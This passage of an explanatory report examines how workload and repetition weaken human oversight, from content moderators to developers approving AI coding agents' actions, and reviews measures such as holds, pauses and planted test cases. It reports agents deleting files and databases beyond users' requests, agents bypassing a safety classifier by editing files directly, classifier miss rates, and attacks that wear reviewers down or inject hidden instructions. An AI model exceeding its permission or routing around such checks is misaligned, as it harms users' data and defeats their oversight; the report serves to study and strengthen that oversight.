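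Repetition raised the moderators' belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. In detection theory terms, they became more inclined to call a headline true, with no clear change in how well they told true from false. If the same happened in their work, they would leave more false claims online and remove fewer true ones. They would appear more tolerant of misinformation, but only because they found it more convincing.

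The researchers then asked some people to rate how accurate the headlines were, rather than how interesting, when they first saw them. Among 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, this removed the effect of repetition on false headlines. It also reduced the effect in a second group of 239 moderators. Those who had first rated interest later rated repeated false headlines 0.09 points higher than new ones. For those who had first rated accuracy, the difference was 0.15 points lower, which made it slightly negative. The estimate of this reduction is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28 points.

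This is good evidence that exposure can affect professionals, but the effect after one repetition was small. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect grew with further exposures, so months on the job might have a larger effect. However, the experiment measured belief, and moderators often apply a written rule regardless of what they believe. The participants also had no quota to meet. TaskUs employed four of the eight researchers, which probably made the study possible but also gave the company a stake in finding a simple remedy.

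A general warning may not be enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that the effect was about as strong when experimenters warned people that some statements might be false. Judging each claim takes more effort than reading a warning, and a moderator who is behind on her quota may instead look only for words that match a rule.

Becoming desensitised to harm is a different process from coming to believe a claim. Lin and colleagues cite Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), who found that repeating descriptions of wrongdoing made them seem more true but made the wrongdoing seem less unethical. The second effect comes closer to a real change in risk tolerance, because people minded the same act less. But that study was not about professional moderators, and we don't know whether their decisions change in the same way.

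Companies can reduce moderators' exposure to hateful content by changing how it is shown to them. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that altered hateful comments, for example by paraphrasing offensive parts. Average accuracy was similar with and without these changes, but the tool slowed the work. If a company introduced it without lowering the quota, moderators would have to either forgo the protection or review comments less carefully.

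### Policy changes, gradual drift and AI review

Companies sometimes change their threshold for removing content openly. In January 2025, Meta announced that its software would proactively search only for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. It would act on milder violations only after a user reported the post. Meta would also require more certainty before removing content. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged that the company would catch less of the harmful material but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

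That is a deliberate decision to accept one kind of harm to reduce another. Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly. These are the company's own measurements, but a higher threshold for removal would be expected to produce both changes.

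When workload shifts a decision threshold, nobody announces the change or records when it happened. The students in the face-matching experiments caught far fewer mismatched pairs by the end of a session, although nobody had told them to be more lenient. If moderators drift in the same way, a user who complains about an abusive post might get a different answer at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning. Users and regulators would find this drift harder to challenge than a published policy, because the company itself may not have noticed it.

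A company could test for such a drift by planting posts with known answers at the start and end of each shift. Removal rates alone would be misleading, because the mix of posts also changes. After Meta's announcement, for instance, we expect moderators to receive fewer mild violations found by software and relatively more user reports. A moderator could then remove a different share of posts while applying the same standards as before.

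The growing use of AI also changes the mix of cases that moderators review. Software was already finding most violations before 2025, and companies have since given it more of the decisions. In August 2025, while planning to cut moderation jobs in Britain, TikTok said automation removed about 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules. Companies publish such totals more readily than data on how difficult the remaining cases are or how long people spend on them. So it isn't clear how much the changes they made in 2025 and 2026 have affected a moderator's typical hour of work.

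An automated system that handles easy posts well could make human oversight more hurried unless the hourly quota falls. Suppose that half the posts in a queue take ten seconds to judge and half take a minute. A moderator can then handle about 103 an hour. If AI takes over all the easy ones, she can handle only 60. If her manager keeps the quota at 100, she has 36 seconds for each difficult post instead of 60, even if far fewer posts now reach people.

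Moderation research offers little evidence of what losing those 24 seconds would do. *Explainability and Hate Speech* and *HateBuffer* both measured how changing the display affected the time taken, but neither was designed to test different time limits. Lin and colleagues varied what moderators thought about, not how long they had. The closest experiment, by Sultan, Tump and colleagues, used news headlines, and its participants weren't moderators working through a shift.

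A company could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It would give moderators posts with independently agreed answers, randomly assign them 15 or 45 seconds per post, and count the lawful posts they removed and the unlawful ones they left up. It should record unanswered posts separately. Telling a 15% rate of wrongful removal from a 10% rate would take about 700 lawful posts at each speed, or seven hours of work per speed at 100 posts an hour. The company would need more in practice, because moderators differ and it would also need enough unlawful posts.

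## Trials and usage records of people approving AI agents' actions

A developer overseeing a coding agent can usually take as long as she likes over each command, because the agent waits for her answer, whereas a content moderator with a quota has only seconds for each post. The pressure on the developer comes from the number of requests, which can reach hundreds in a session. In 2026, Anthropic and several research groups published figures on how people handle these requests.

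### How a coding agent asks permission

A language model can delete a file only by writing a text request that an ordinary program, called a harness, carries out on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model requests an action, the harness may ask the user to approve it, and the result goes back to the model, which then requests the next action.

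The harness determines which of the agent's actions need the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. Some other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, let the agent edit files in the project folder without asking.

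The approval prompt shows a command, but not what the command will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a short script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and searched for both the old word and the new one. The user could approve it and opt out of future prompts for that kind of edit. Even a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

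### The trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that "auto mode" would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, replaces the user as the reviewer of the agent's actions. To test whether this was at least as safe as asking people for approval, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor.

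The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

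| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, or one extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a person would have to answer about 176,000 prompts for each extra catch, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds per prompt.

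Testers were less likely to stop the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the two checks had made unrelated errors, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognize as harmful.

People may be more careful with their own computers than these testers were. The testers couldn't destroy anything valuable, and some may have assumed that a research company wouldn't let them. Under the formula for the best threshold, someone who expects no loss from a harmful command should allow everything. A developer whose folder holds the only copy of the customer records has much more reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

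Anthropic was also defending a change to its product, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It says its team and enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but both success rates depend on which dangerous commands the experimenters chose.

### Why testers stopped fewer commands later in a session

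Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation and resembles the drift in the face-matching experiments.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic did not assign session lengths at random, and testers who click quickly get through more prompts. Suppose one tester in six read every prompt and stopped every dangerous command, while the rest approved everything without reading from the start. The early rate would be 17%. If the readers were slow enough to make up only one in twenty of the testers who got past 50 prompts, the late rate would be 5%, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

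Records that follow the same people over time make habituation more plausible. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers' approval rate for AI agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. Approval rates for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, and the agents' submissions did not get smaller. So reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone, though better code from the agents could explain part of the rise.

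The trial can't show how people respond to a shorter decision window, because Anthropic did not vary the time per prompt. It shows only what may happen as the number of earlier prompts grows, and habituation explains that better than a change in risk tolerance does. The command was as dangerous at the 50th prompt as at the fifth, and nothing in the trial gave testers a new reason to care less about the harm, though they may have come to care less anyway.

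A count of the harmless prompts that testers refused would help narrow down the explanation. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless prompts early in the session, which is the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users reject prompts. Here is what would happen to that rate if the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from 17% to 5%:

| What changed | Harmless prompts refused later in the session |
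|---|---|
| Testers became worse at telling the two kinds apart, but refused as many harmless prompts as before | 3% |
| Testers approved most prompts without reading them | 0.9% |
| Testers read as well as before but required stronger evidence | 0.5% |

The last two rates are close, so the experimenters should also ask testers what the command would have done. Among testers who approved it, those who can describe the deletion accepted the risk, and those who can't probably never read the prompt.

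An attacker could exploit habituation by filling a session with harmless requests before a harmful one. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

### Tests in which the classifier missed more

The classifier's 89% depends on the test as much as the testers' 13.6% does. Anthropic had earlier tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, as Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports. Two groups of outside researchers found much higher miss rates:

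| Test | Actions the classifier should have blocked | Share it allowed | Acceptable actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, trial with testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, real cases | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary requests |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 | 54% | 37% |

Ji and colleagues built 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, in which the request often leaves unclear exactly what the agent may touch. According to Machine Heart, auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without review by the classifier that can block its actions. When the expected command was missing, the agent often made the change by editing files directly, which bypassed the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did review, it failed to stop 70% of those it should have blocked.

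*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a later version of Claude Code on the same tasks. The classifier allowed 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the user's permission. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, the classifier allowed 10 in one run and 16 in another. The equivalent check in Codex allowed 93% of that agent's unauthorised actions, and the one in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, allowed 80% of that agent's.

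Across the three products, 132 of 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that nobody had told the checker about. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files. The correct answer allows it to delete only her own, but she doesn't say in the request whose files she means. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and tested the same actions again, the share of unauthorised actions that Claude Code's classifier allowed fell from 67% to 8%. The share of acceptable actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%.

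A person may therefore have more to contribute than Anthropic's trial suggests. A developer usually knows whose files she wants to delete, while a tester hired to work on someone else's project does not. The trial could not reveal this advantage because it used clearly dangerous commands. But the developer can use what she knows only if she reads the prompt. Neither group of outside researchers had people review the same actions.

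Both the person and the classifier would miss some harmful actions. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked the agent to publish a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed that command, but the tool also overwrote a source file. In another case, a requested database update deleted three tables. A careful user reading either approval prompt would have seen only the command they had asked for.

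The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in August 2026 that he fully believed auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A testing firm hired by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against newer Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison worried about a subtler attack, in which a project's testing instructions tell the agent to fetch a file with a tool that secretly steals data.

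### What users approve in their own work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. The rate was 97% in Anthropic's August figures. Either rate is alarming only if users should have rejected more prompts. If fewer than 3% of the commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of them.

Users reject plans much more often. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything an agent shows them. A plan also comes only once and is mostly in ordinary language. But users can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, even if nothing in it is dangerous, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure a difference in attention.

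Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Among these records, users' decision to turn prompts off is the clearest sign that getting many requests makes people accept more risk. Zhong and colleagues say that users take this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. These users decide in advance to let commands run unseen, which is different from missing a warning in a hurry.

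A user who turns the prompts off may still care about her files as much as before. If she would have stopped only one dangerous command in twenty, as testers did late in a session, she gives up little protection. Reading 100 prompts at ten seconds each would take her about 17 minutes. The prompts have become a poor use of her time, partly because there are so many. A user who would have read them carefully gives up much more protection by turning them off.

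Waiting agents add to the pressure. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study of the company's staff. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". A person who spends longer on one agent's request keeps the others waiting.

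### Experienced users and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

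Experienced users have moved from approving each action to letting the agent act unless they interrupt it. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and they do suggest that these users are still watching. But users who get no approval prompts can correct the agent only by interrupting it, so more interruptions could reflect this change as much as greater vigilance.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions can also easily come too late. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but deleting a folder may take less than a second. A user who looks up every half-minute can redirect a long task but has little chance of stopping that deletion.

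The comparison has a problem similar to the one with session length in the testers' trial. It covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within about five months. These unusually heavy users may have preferred to work without prompts from the start.

### Harm in sessions that Anthropic had flagged

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model rate the worst outcomes from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and rate how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

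These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the system flags sessions differently in the two modes, the percentages can differ even when the modes are equally safe.

Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm. If the system flagged all ten in each mode, along with enough others to total 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. This could happen if, for instance, the system flagged every session in which the classifier blocked a command. Many harmless auto mode sessions would then be flagged, making auto mode look safer. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag.

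Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends manual review of the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. If users were already doing this in May and June, the manual sessions would have included more work in which a mistake could cause serious damage. The comparison would be more convincing if the company randomly assigned users to a mode and counted serious harm in all their sessions.

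### Public reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 harnesses, and most came from GitHub. In 158 reports, the agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack the system, and 83 described weaknesses without showing any damage. The researchers used an AI agent to label the causes and reviewed its labels by hand.

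Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some reports involved both. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Like accident inquiries, these reports leave out most of the dangerous actions that people stopped, so they can't show how often approval fails. They also don't show that turning prompts off makes damage more likely. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reported incidents, but that is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off, which is a quarter. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different products and periods.

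The reports help explain why users may go on trusting an agent that damages their files. Of the reports that mentioned when the user found out, 10% described harm the user noticed only later, and 8% described harm the affected user never noticed. A user who judges the danger from experience will accept too much risk if some of the harm stays hidden. The damage may also be beyond repair by the time she finds out. Of the reports that mentioned recovery, 40% involved damage that was at least partly permanent.

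### Following an agent's lead without a countdown

People may let an agent decide for them even when they have plenty of time for each decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a realistic statistical task. Each analyst used Claude Code to estimate how well an advisory programme for farmers had worked, then recommended whether a fictional cooperative should expand or close it.

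The analysts had to make four decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had a hidden instruction to make an honest case for that answer and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts knew about this.

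A coin flip decided which answer each agent favoured, and the analysts chose that answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent argued against a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But the four earlier coin flips alone were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

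Haste over individual decisions can't easily explain this. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the analysts took a median of 65 minutes over five decisions and did not face hundreds of prompts. A better explanation may be that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, which happened on 77% of the decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

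The results show that an expert's approval can be weak evidence of independent judgement. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because both answers were reasonable. IT之家 reports serious flaws in only 6% of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55% of those done without it. The results therefore don't measure sensitivity or a threshold for stopping harm.

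The trial used a single task with artificial data, in a field new to the analysts. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to take sides, but an ordinary agent can have a consistent lean too. When they ran an agent without that instruction, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

People with more expertise may be more willing to spend time checking an agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often left part of the test unfinished so they could check what the agent had done.

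## Ways to keep thresholds steady when agents act fast

Giving an overseer more time won't always help, since the analysts who followed their agent's lead had about an hour for five decisions. The right measure depends on why harmful actions get through. An overseer who accepts more risk because others are waiting needs a shorter queue, or a decision made before the queue forms. One who notices less needs fewer or clearer cases, and one who runs out of time needs a different default.

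| Measure | What it mainly counters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limits agreed before work starts | Accepting more risk under pressure | Trading records, a test of automated checks |
| Automatic pause when a total is exceeded | The default deciding | Trading records |
| Holding irreversible actions | The default deciding, noticing less | Company practice |
| Reviewing plans instead of commands | Noticing less | Rejection rates in one product |
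| Enforced waiting | Answering by reflex | Experiments with gambles and AI advice |
| Accuracy prompts | Noticing less | Experiments with headlines |
| Staffing to the arrival rate | Noticing less, avoiding stops because they cause delay | Queueing theory |
| Automated screening | Noticing less | A company trial, outside tests with worse results |

None of these methods corrects a risk tolerance that someone else set badly. Several increase its effect, because they replace the overseer's judgement in the moment with a choice she or her employer made earlier.

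### Deciding before the agent starts

An overseer can't become more lenient about an action she never has to judge. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use their settings to block the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Claude Code's automated check is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

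Citigroup's hard blocks give some support for fixed limits, since they cancelled more than half of the mistaken basket while the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Written rules also help automated checks. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to users' requests, the checks missed far fewer unauthorised actions.

A fixed limit also blocks the rare deletion that should go ahead. People may respond by writing exceptions so broad that they remove the limit. Anthropic's auto mode ignores any user rule that would let an agent run anything. Limits can also stay in place after the conditions they suited have changed, as happened with one that Citigroup loosened early in the pandemic. An expiry date would have forced someone to review it.

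Reviewing an agent's plan lets a person make one decision instead of hundreds of small ones, usually with no countdown. Users reject far more plans than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. But an agent may depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Someone reviewing a plan to "remove outdated backups" can't tell from it that the agent will count the only copy of the customer records as outdated.

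Mitchell and colleagues suggest two additions. First, the reviewer can write down her own view, such as which folders the agent must leave alone, before she sees the agent's. This makes her less likely to adopt the agent's view and leaves a record to compare with her later decisions. Second, the agent can finish a unit of work and show her all the changes together so she can see how they fit, though this check comes too late for anything she can't undo.

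### Pauses, holds and waits

If an agent deletes ten files a second and a person needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it, the agent will delete about 300 files. An automatic pause after 50 deletions limits the loss to 50, because the agent no longer continues by default until the person reacts. A running total can also reveal a problem when each deletion may look harmless on its own. The pause does not prevent a single action from causing serious damage at once.

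How much an overseer can infer from a pause depends on which count of blocked actions triggers it. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and its check wrongly blocks about 0.4% of ordinary actions. If those errors were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times, so a pause after three straight blocks would be strong evidence of trouble. In practice, errors cluster, because an agent that is wrongly blocked may try something similar. Twenty blocks in a session are weaker evidence, since 5,000 harmless actions would produce that many on average. Harmful actions that the check allows don't add to either count.

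Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. If it has moved only half of a database, both halves may be unusable. A pause can also shift problems elsewhere, for instance to other agents waiting for the result, much as the trading halts made some firms more nervous.

Holding only the irreversible actions for review avoids many of these interruptions. If 10 of an agent's 500 commands are irreversible, a reviewer with half an hour can spend three minutes on each of them, compared with less than four seconds per command if she had to read all 500. A held action doesn't run until she approves it, even if she runs out of time.

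According to Anthropic, Claude Code sorts actions partly by whether they can be undone. The agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files in the project folder because version control keeps earlier versions that the user can restore. Most other actions go to the automated check. Vorwerck describes customers who also approve some actions themselves. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let the check approve messages to other people, which nobody can take back once they are read.

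It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. The same command to reset a project may discard a week of work or nothing, depending on whether the user has committed her changes. Anthropic now gives its check that information before the check evaluates such commands. Reversibility also depends on when people find the damage, because a backup kept for 30 days can't help someone who discovers the loss on day 40.

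An enforced wait keeps the reviewer from answering by reflex. In the earlier experiments, waiting made people somewhat more cautious about losses and reduced over-reliance among those who highly trusted an AI. However, neither result came from people approving an agent's commands. A reviewer can also sit through the wait without considering the command.

A forced wait also takes up the reviewer's time. Suppose 110 requests arrive per hour and she needs 20 seconds for each. Under the queueing formula, a request waits about 31 seconds on average before she starts on it. Adding ten seconds to every review raises that to 330 seconds. The extra delay gives her a new reason to avoid stopping anything, so a forced wait suits a few grave actions better than every prompt. It doesn't help when the response can't be delayed, as with an incoming missile.

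### Prompts and people

Accuracy prompts are meant to influence what the overseer believes and notices. When moderators rated a headline's accuracy the first time they saw it, repetition had less effect on their later judgements. For overseeing agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A reviewer who has to name the files that a command will delete can't answer without reading the command.

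The moderator experiment measured belief in headlines, not decisions to stop an action, so the effect on approvals is a guess. If a question appeared with every command, people would soon click through it without thinking. It probably works best when it is rare and software can check the answer, such as the number of files affected.

Adding a reviewer has clearer effects, at least on the queue. If 110 requests an hour take 30 seconds each, a second reviewer would cut the average wait from 330 seconds to about eight. A stop then delays hardly anyone, so reviewers have one less reason to let doubtful actions through. The employer has to pay two people who are each busy 46% of the time, which will look wasteful to anyone who counts approvals per hour. The arrangement also breaks down quickly if developers start more agents, because two reviewers handling 240 requests an hour would be as far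 behind as one handling 120.

More staff won't help if their employer punishes them for intervening. The EDPS gives the example of Polish job centres, where advisers were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into groups. They had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. The tolerance for risk also came from management in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff had targets for the number of notices and often processed them without proper review.

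A second reviewer can also check the first. If either can stop an action and their errors are independent, two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful actions and wrongly stop 10% of harmless ones will together miss 4% and wrongly stop 19%. Their errors won't be independent, though, if both are looking at the same misleading screen. The EDPS notes that hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second encourages independent judgement, while showing it allows more reflection when there is time.

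### How more escalation can let more harm through

A company that screens actions automatically has to decide how many to pass on to a person. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan uses a simulation to show how passing on more can reduce safety.

First, a language model scores each action from 0 to 100 for risk. Actions below a chosen score go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. She catches every harmful action among the first *C* that she reviews, where *C* is her capacity. After that, each further review lowers her chance of catching harm by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

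reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards, and her catch rate never recovers. Harm can therefore get through because the screen didn't escalate it or because she was tired when she saw it. Lowering the escalation threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

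Turan ran this on 125 actions, 83 of which counted as harmful:

| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate that lets least harm through | Harm let through at that rate | Harm let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 harmful actions, while the best escalation rate lets through about 35.

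No human reviewer took part in Turan's study. Turan assumed the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% floor, and acknowledges that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. The risk scores came from a real language model. Turan alone decided which actions were harmful, and 52 of the 83 labelled harmful only needed a person's approval, which a good reviewer might well give. A language model also played three reviewers with different roles. The cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, so which actions count as harmful also depends on the risk tolerance of whoever labels them.

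The simulation's numbers are a poor guide to any real team. Two-thirds of its actions were harmful, whereas a real reviewer may see hundreds of harmless actions for each harmful one. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but testers in Anthropic's trial stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If people review poorly from the start and barely get worse, extra escalation does little harm to safety but also brings little benefit.

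We can get a more realistic picture by combining Turan's reviewer with error rates from Anthropic's check, which works in two stages. A fast filter looks at each action and flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage reasons about what the filter flagged. The filter alone misses 6.6% of harmful actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones. Both stages together miss 17% but flag only 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, evenly spread through the day, and that the reviewer has a capacity of 25:

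| Sent to the reviewer | Actions she reviews | Harmful actions the screen allows | Harmful actions she misses | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Whatever the fast filter flags | 94 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Whatever both stages flag | 12 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

The screen that misses the most harm gives the safest result because it tires the reviewer least. If she never tired, the safety ranking of the screens would reverse. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases. Also, Claude Code doesn't normally send blocked actions to a person, because the agent first looks for another way to do the task.

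The simulation also supports rotating reviewers, though Turan doesn't make this point. Five fresh reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could handle all 125 actions without missing one. Real people wouldn't be this reliable, but it suggests that a company with tired reviewers should consider sharing the work among more people before it decides to escalate fewer actions.

### Measuring drift with planted cases

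A company can test whether its reviewers tire, or become more lenient when rushed, by planting cases with known answers. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether she caught them. Her responses to ordinary bags show how often she raises a false alarm. When the planted case is an AI agent's command, it must never run, even if the reviewer approves it.

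Suppose a company plants 200 cases at a slow pace and 200 at a fast one, half of them harmful each time. It decides at random which cases appear at which pace, and it alternates fast and slow sessions so that the reviewers have handled equally many commands at both. At the slow pace, reviewers stop 80 of the 100 harmful cases and 10 of the 100 harmless ones. At the fast pace they stop only 65 of the harmful ones. The harmless cases then show what has changed:

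| | Slow pace | Fast pace, if the threshold moved | Fast pace, if sensitivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases stopped | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| Harmless cases stopped | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Threshold (likelihood ratio) | 1.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

To get the last two rows, convert each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, the point below which that share of the curve lies. Call the position for harmful cases stopped *h* and the one for harmless cases stopped *f*. Then:

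d′ = *h* − *f*

ln(threshold) = (*f*² − *h*²) / 2

At the slow pace, 80% gives *h* = 0.84 and 10% gives *f* = −1.28. So d′ is 2.12 and the logarithm of the threshold is 0.47, which makes the threshold about 1.6.

With 200 cases at each pace, these estimates are rough. If the fast reviewers stop four harmless cases, the threshold has risen 2.7-fold, with a 95% range from 1.1 to 6.8. The change in d′ is close to zero but could be 0.7 either way, so a moderate loss of sensitivity is still possible. If they stop 20 harmless cases, d′ has fallen by 0.9, with a range from 0.3 to 1.5, and the change in the threshold may be anywhere from a halving to a 40% rise. The test can identify the main cause of a large shift, but it can't rule out a smaller change in the other measure. Halving the ranges takes four times as many cases. The ranges are also valid only if decisions are independent, so a team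 of very different reviewers would need more cases.

Even with only 400 planted cases, reviewers have to answer 8,000 commands if one in 20 is planted. The fast half takes nearly six hours at five seconds each, and the slow half takes 33 hours at 30 seconds each. Planting cases more often would save time but make harm look common, and reviewers who expect harm would probably stop more commands. Keeping the share of planted cases the same at both paces keeps the comparison between them valid, though the measured rates won't carry over to ordinary work.

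A higher threshold still doesn't prove that reviewers have become more tolerant of risk. To rule out the other explanations, the company should count unanswered cases separately, make sure a stop delays nobody, and ask reviewers after some of the planted cases how likely they thought harm was. The company can wait until the test is over to tell reviewers what they missed, because that feedback may change how they decide.

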